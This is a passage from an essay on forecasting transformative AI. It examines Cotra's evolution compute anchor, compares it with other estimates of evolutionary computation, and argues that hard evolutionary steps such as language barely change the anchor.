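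The timing argument allows at most one hard step since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. If a forecaster learns that language was easy to evolve, she should therefore think it somewhat more likely that brain growth was a hard step. Training on human text would not supply that step, but developers can make their networks larger without waiting for a mutation.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

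Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, then work out when developers will be able to afford it. Luck in evolution could directly affect these forecasts, because one estimate of the computation needed is based on evolution.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra wrote it while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers could train "transformative" AI, which she expected could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Since nobody had built such a system, she used facts about biology as reference points, or anchors.

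The evolution anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation going on at any moment, she uses nematodes, tiny worms that are extremely numerous. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and she assumes that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 arithmetic operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second for all of them, and

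10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

An estimate for the whole animal kingdom can count only worms because including larger brains doesn't change the total much. Today's 7 billion or so people, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, add up to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second, slightly less than the worms. For most of history, there were far fewer people.

Cotra combined this with five other estimates and gave each a weight. Three of them assume a neural network somewhat larger than a human brain and differ in how much experience the network needs for each useful piece of feedback. All the figures assume the training methods of 2020.

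| Starting point | Middle estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one person's brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
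| More than any of these | none | 10% |

She didn't think developers would need to repeat evolution. Wild populations were probably much larger than a search for intelligence requires, and whether an animal survives is a noisy test of how clever it is. She considered lowering the anchor but left it at 10⁴¹, partly because she might have undercounted. For example, evolving the first neurons may have taken a lot of computation that she didn't include.

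Selection effects affect the last row. If a hard step binds AI, even 10⁴¹ operations could fall short, and Cotra assumed that if they did, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Suppose that her 10% makes no allowance for language. A 40% chance that the step binds AI would raise the last row to 46%, while the 6.2% chance from the worked example would raise it to only 15.6%. Cotra thought that 25% could be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, so the inherited-text argument moves the last row from near the edge of what she considered reasonable to well inside it.

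### Counting neurons instead of worms

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012 by counting neurons. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, which they considered a generous figure because most small insects have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, giving 10²⁵ neurons.

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. A realistic model of the neuron's electrical behavior takes 1.2 million, and a more detailed one that divides the cell into compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A model that represents groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one.

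They estimated that simulating a billion years of this in one year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a total rather than a speed, so comparing the two requires multiplying their range by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Their inputs reproduce the top of the range but not the bottom. Even the least demanding model they mention would take about one operation per neuron per second. Running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than life would then take 10³⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ in total. Cotra's figure is therefore inside the published range but just below the corrected minimum of 3 × 10⁴¹.

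In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt checked Cotra's anchor in a different way. They estimated how much computation living things could have done with the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. The result is 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of the whole human body. Ahuja and Schmidt consider these upper limits, because most living things probably process information less efficiently than people do. Both are slightly below Cotra's total of 10⁴¹, which suggests that her total isn't far too low, provided that evolution's useful work was the kind of computation that brains do.

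None of the three estimates includes much computation for simulating the animals' surroundings. Evolution tested animals in a physical world that already existed, but engineers would have to simulate one or find a test that needs less computation. Shulman and Bostrom expected abstract tasks designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. They thought engineers could cut the total by many orders of magnitude, though they had no good way to estimate how many: "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude."

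### The largest known training run

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI. Developers often keep these figures private, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes, so there may have been larger runs.

The evolution anchor, 10⁴¹, is 200 trillion times larger. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, reaching the anchor would take about another 20 years. But part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for that long.

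Language models learned to write fluently with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. Training a network may be a far more efficient search than natural selection, or the network may have benefited from text written by people, whom evolution first had to produce. We can't tell from fluency alone how much each contributed. Cotra's examples are better evidence of efficient search because they involve abilities that animals had long before language. Networks had made substantial progress on recognizing objects and controlling movement with far less computation than evolution had used. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, fewer than she estimates animals' nervous systems together perform in one second.

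### What luck does to the total

The evolution anchor is based on the history of one planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution does this in only one planetary history in a million, repeating it on computers would take about a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ operations. If it does so in only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the method is hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about simulating evolution on many planets, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an adjustment for selection effects of up to six orders of magnitude, which it credits to Ege Erdil.

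Multiplying the whole total in this way assumes that every failed attempt has to start again from the first neurons. If the improbable event came near the end, as language did, an engineer could save the simulation just before it and rerun only the last part. Let E be the computation up to that point, R the computation in the last part, and p the chance that one run of the last part succeeds. The expected cost is

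(E + R) / p without saving, and E + R / p with saving.

How much this helps depends on how small R is. Shulman and Bostrom's figures give fewer than 10⁷ people before agriculture, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, so fewer than 10¹⁸ human neurons existed at any time, compared with 10²⁵ in all animals. The 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees are 0.6% of the billion years in their estimate. The human line therefore accounts for at most

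(10¹⁸ / 10²⁵) × 0.006 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

of all the neural computation since nervous systems arose. The engineer could rerun that stretch about 1.7 billion times before doubling the total. If one run in a million succeeded, saving would reduce the expected cost from a million times the evolution anchor to 1.0006 times.

Counting neurons may understate the human share, because human neurons have many connections. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, 10⁷ people do 10²² operations per second, a thousandth of her total for all animals. Six million years is 1% of her 600 million, so the human share is 10⁻⁵. Rerunning the human part 100,000 times would double the total.

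Either figure is much larger than an ordinary hard step requires. A step with an expected wait of 10 billion years would take about 1,700 reruns of 6 million years each. Language would double the total only if its expected wait was around 10¹⁶ years on the neuron count, or 600 billion years on Cotra's figures. So if language was the only hard step, it could be much too unlikely to evolve on most planets and still make almost no difference to the evolution anchor. It would matter only if it was extraordinarily improbable, which we can't rule out because of the observation selection effect.

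The calculation makes several assumptions that favor the engineer. It assumes that the simulated ape she saves could lead to language. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could, because it did, but a simulated ape that seemed equally clever might have a brain that could never support language, however many times she reran its evolution. She would then have to go back to a much earlier point. The calculation also assumes that the luck came within the last 6 million years, that each rerun has the same small chance of success, and that simulating bodies and surroundings takes little compute. But it works against her by assuming larger brains than human ancestors had for most of that period, so R is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

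On Cotra's figures, even one rerun would take about 2 × 10³⁶ operations, which is 4 billion times as many as Grok 4 and far beyond any current developer. Developers don't plan to evolve simulated apes, but the calculation is useful for judging claims that selection effects make computation-based forecasts much too optimistic. Those claims are strongest for hard steps early in the history of nervous systems, where saving would help least because nearly all the computation came afterward. They are much weaker for language, even without counting the text people have already written.

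### What current forecasts use

Cotra's forecast put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data suggest they became about three times as efficient each year. Together with growth in computing power, this multiplied the effective computation available for training by 10.7 each year, compared with the 3.6 that the earlier forecasts assumed. With the newer numbers, a later version of her model by Tom Davidson gives an estimate of 2030.

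The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. According to the review, removing every anchor except the one based on the human brain with feedback after hours to days barely changes the estimate, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.) A month's work on the odds that language would evolve would therefore have improved this model much less than a month's work on the rate of algorithmic progress.

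More recent forecasts often start from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the length of the tasks that systems can complete. According to the same review, it guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement. Comparing current systems with that threshold doesn't require knowing how lucky evolution was. A hard step would matter only if it stopped task lengths from growing before systems reached the threshold, for example because longer projects required a capacity for invention that training doesn't provide.

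The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters instead. The median from such a survey combines forecasts from people who may have thought about hard steps with forecasts from people who never did, so we can't use it to work out how much anyone lowered their forecast because language was hard to evolve. Most of the people surveyed had probably been watching language models skip the invention of language for years by training on text, so someone who adopts the median as her own forecast has no good reason to raise it on that account.
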